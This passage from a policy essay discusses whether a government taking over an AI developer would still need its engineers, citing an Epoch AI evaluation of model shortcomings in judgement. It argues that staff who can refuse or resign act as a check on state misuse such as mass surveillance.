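In November, the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Scored against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Epoch studies trends in AI and does not train frontier models, so its tasks differ from a developer's, and a state might inherit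 stronger models than Epoch could test. But the weaknesses Epoch found were in judgement, which a developer would most need from a small remaining staff.

Curran could therefore be right within a few years, but a government that took over a developer in December 2026 would still need many of its people. Automation would probably first reduce the number of staff needed and make those who remained more important. Axios notes that companies are placing extraordinary value on a few people who can direct AI research, even as they try to automate it. OpenAI reportedly rehired Weng to work on that kind of automation. High pay would cost less in total with a smaller staff, but each departure could do more damage.

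Kirsch's objection gets stronger as Curran's prediction comes true. At present, a government that wanted to use a developer for mass surveillance would need the cooperation of engineers who could refuse or resign. If AI models could do the work, the government could proceed without those engineers and save their salaries. A state that wanted to preserve this check would have to keep employing some people it no longer needed for research, and give them the legal power to stop a project.
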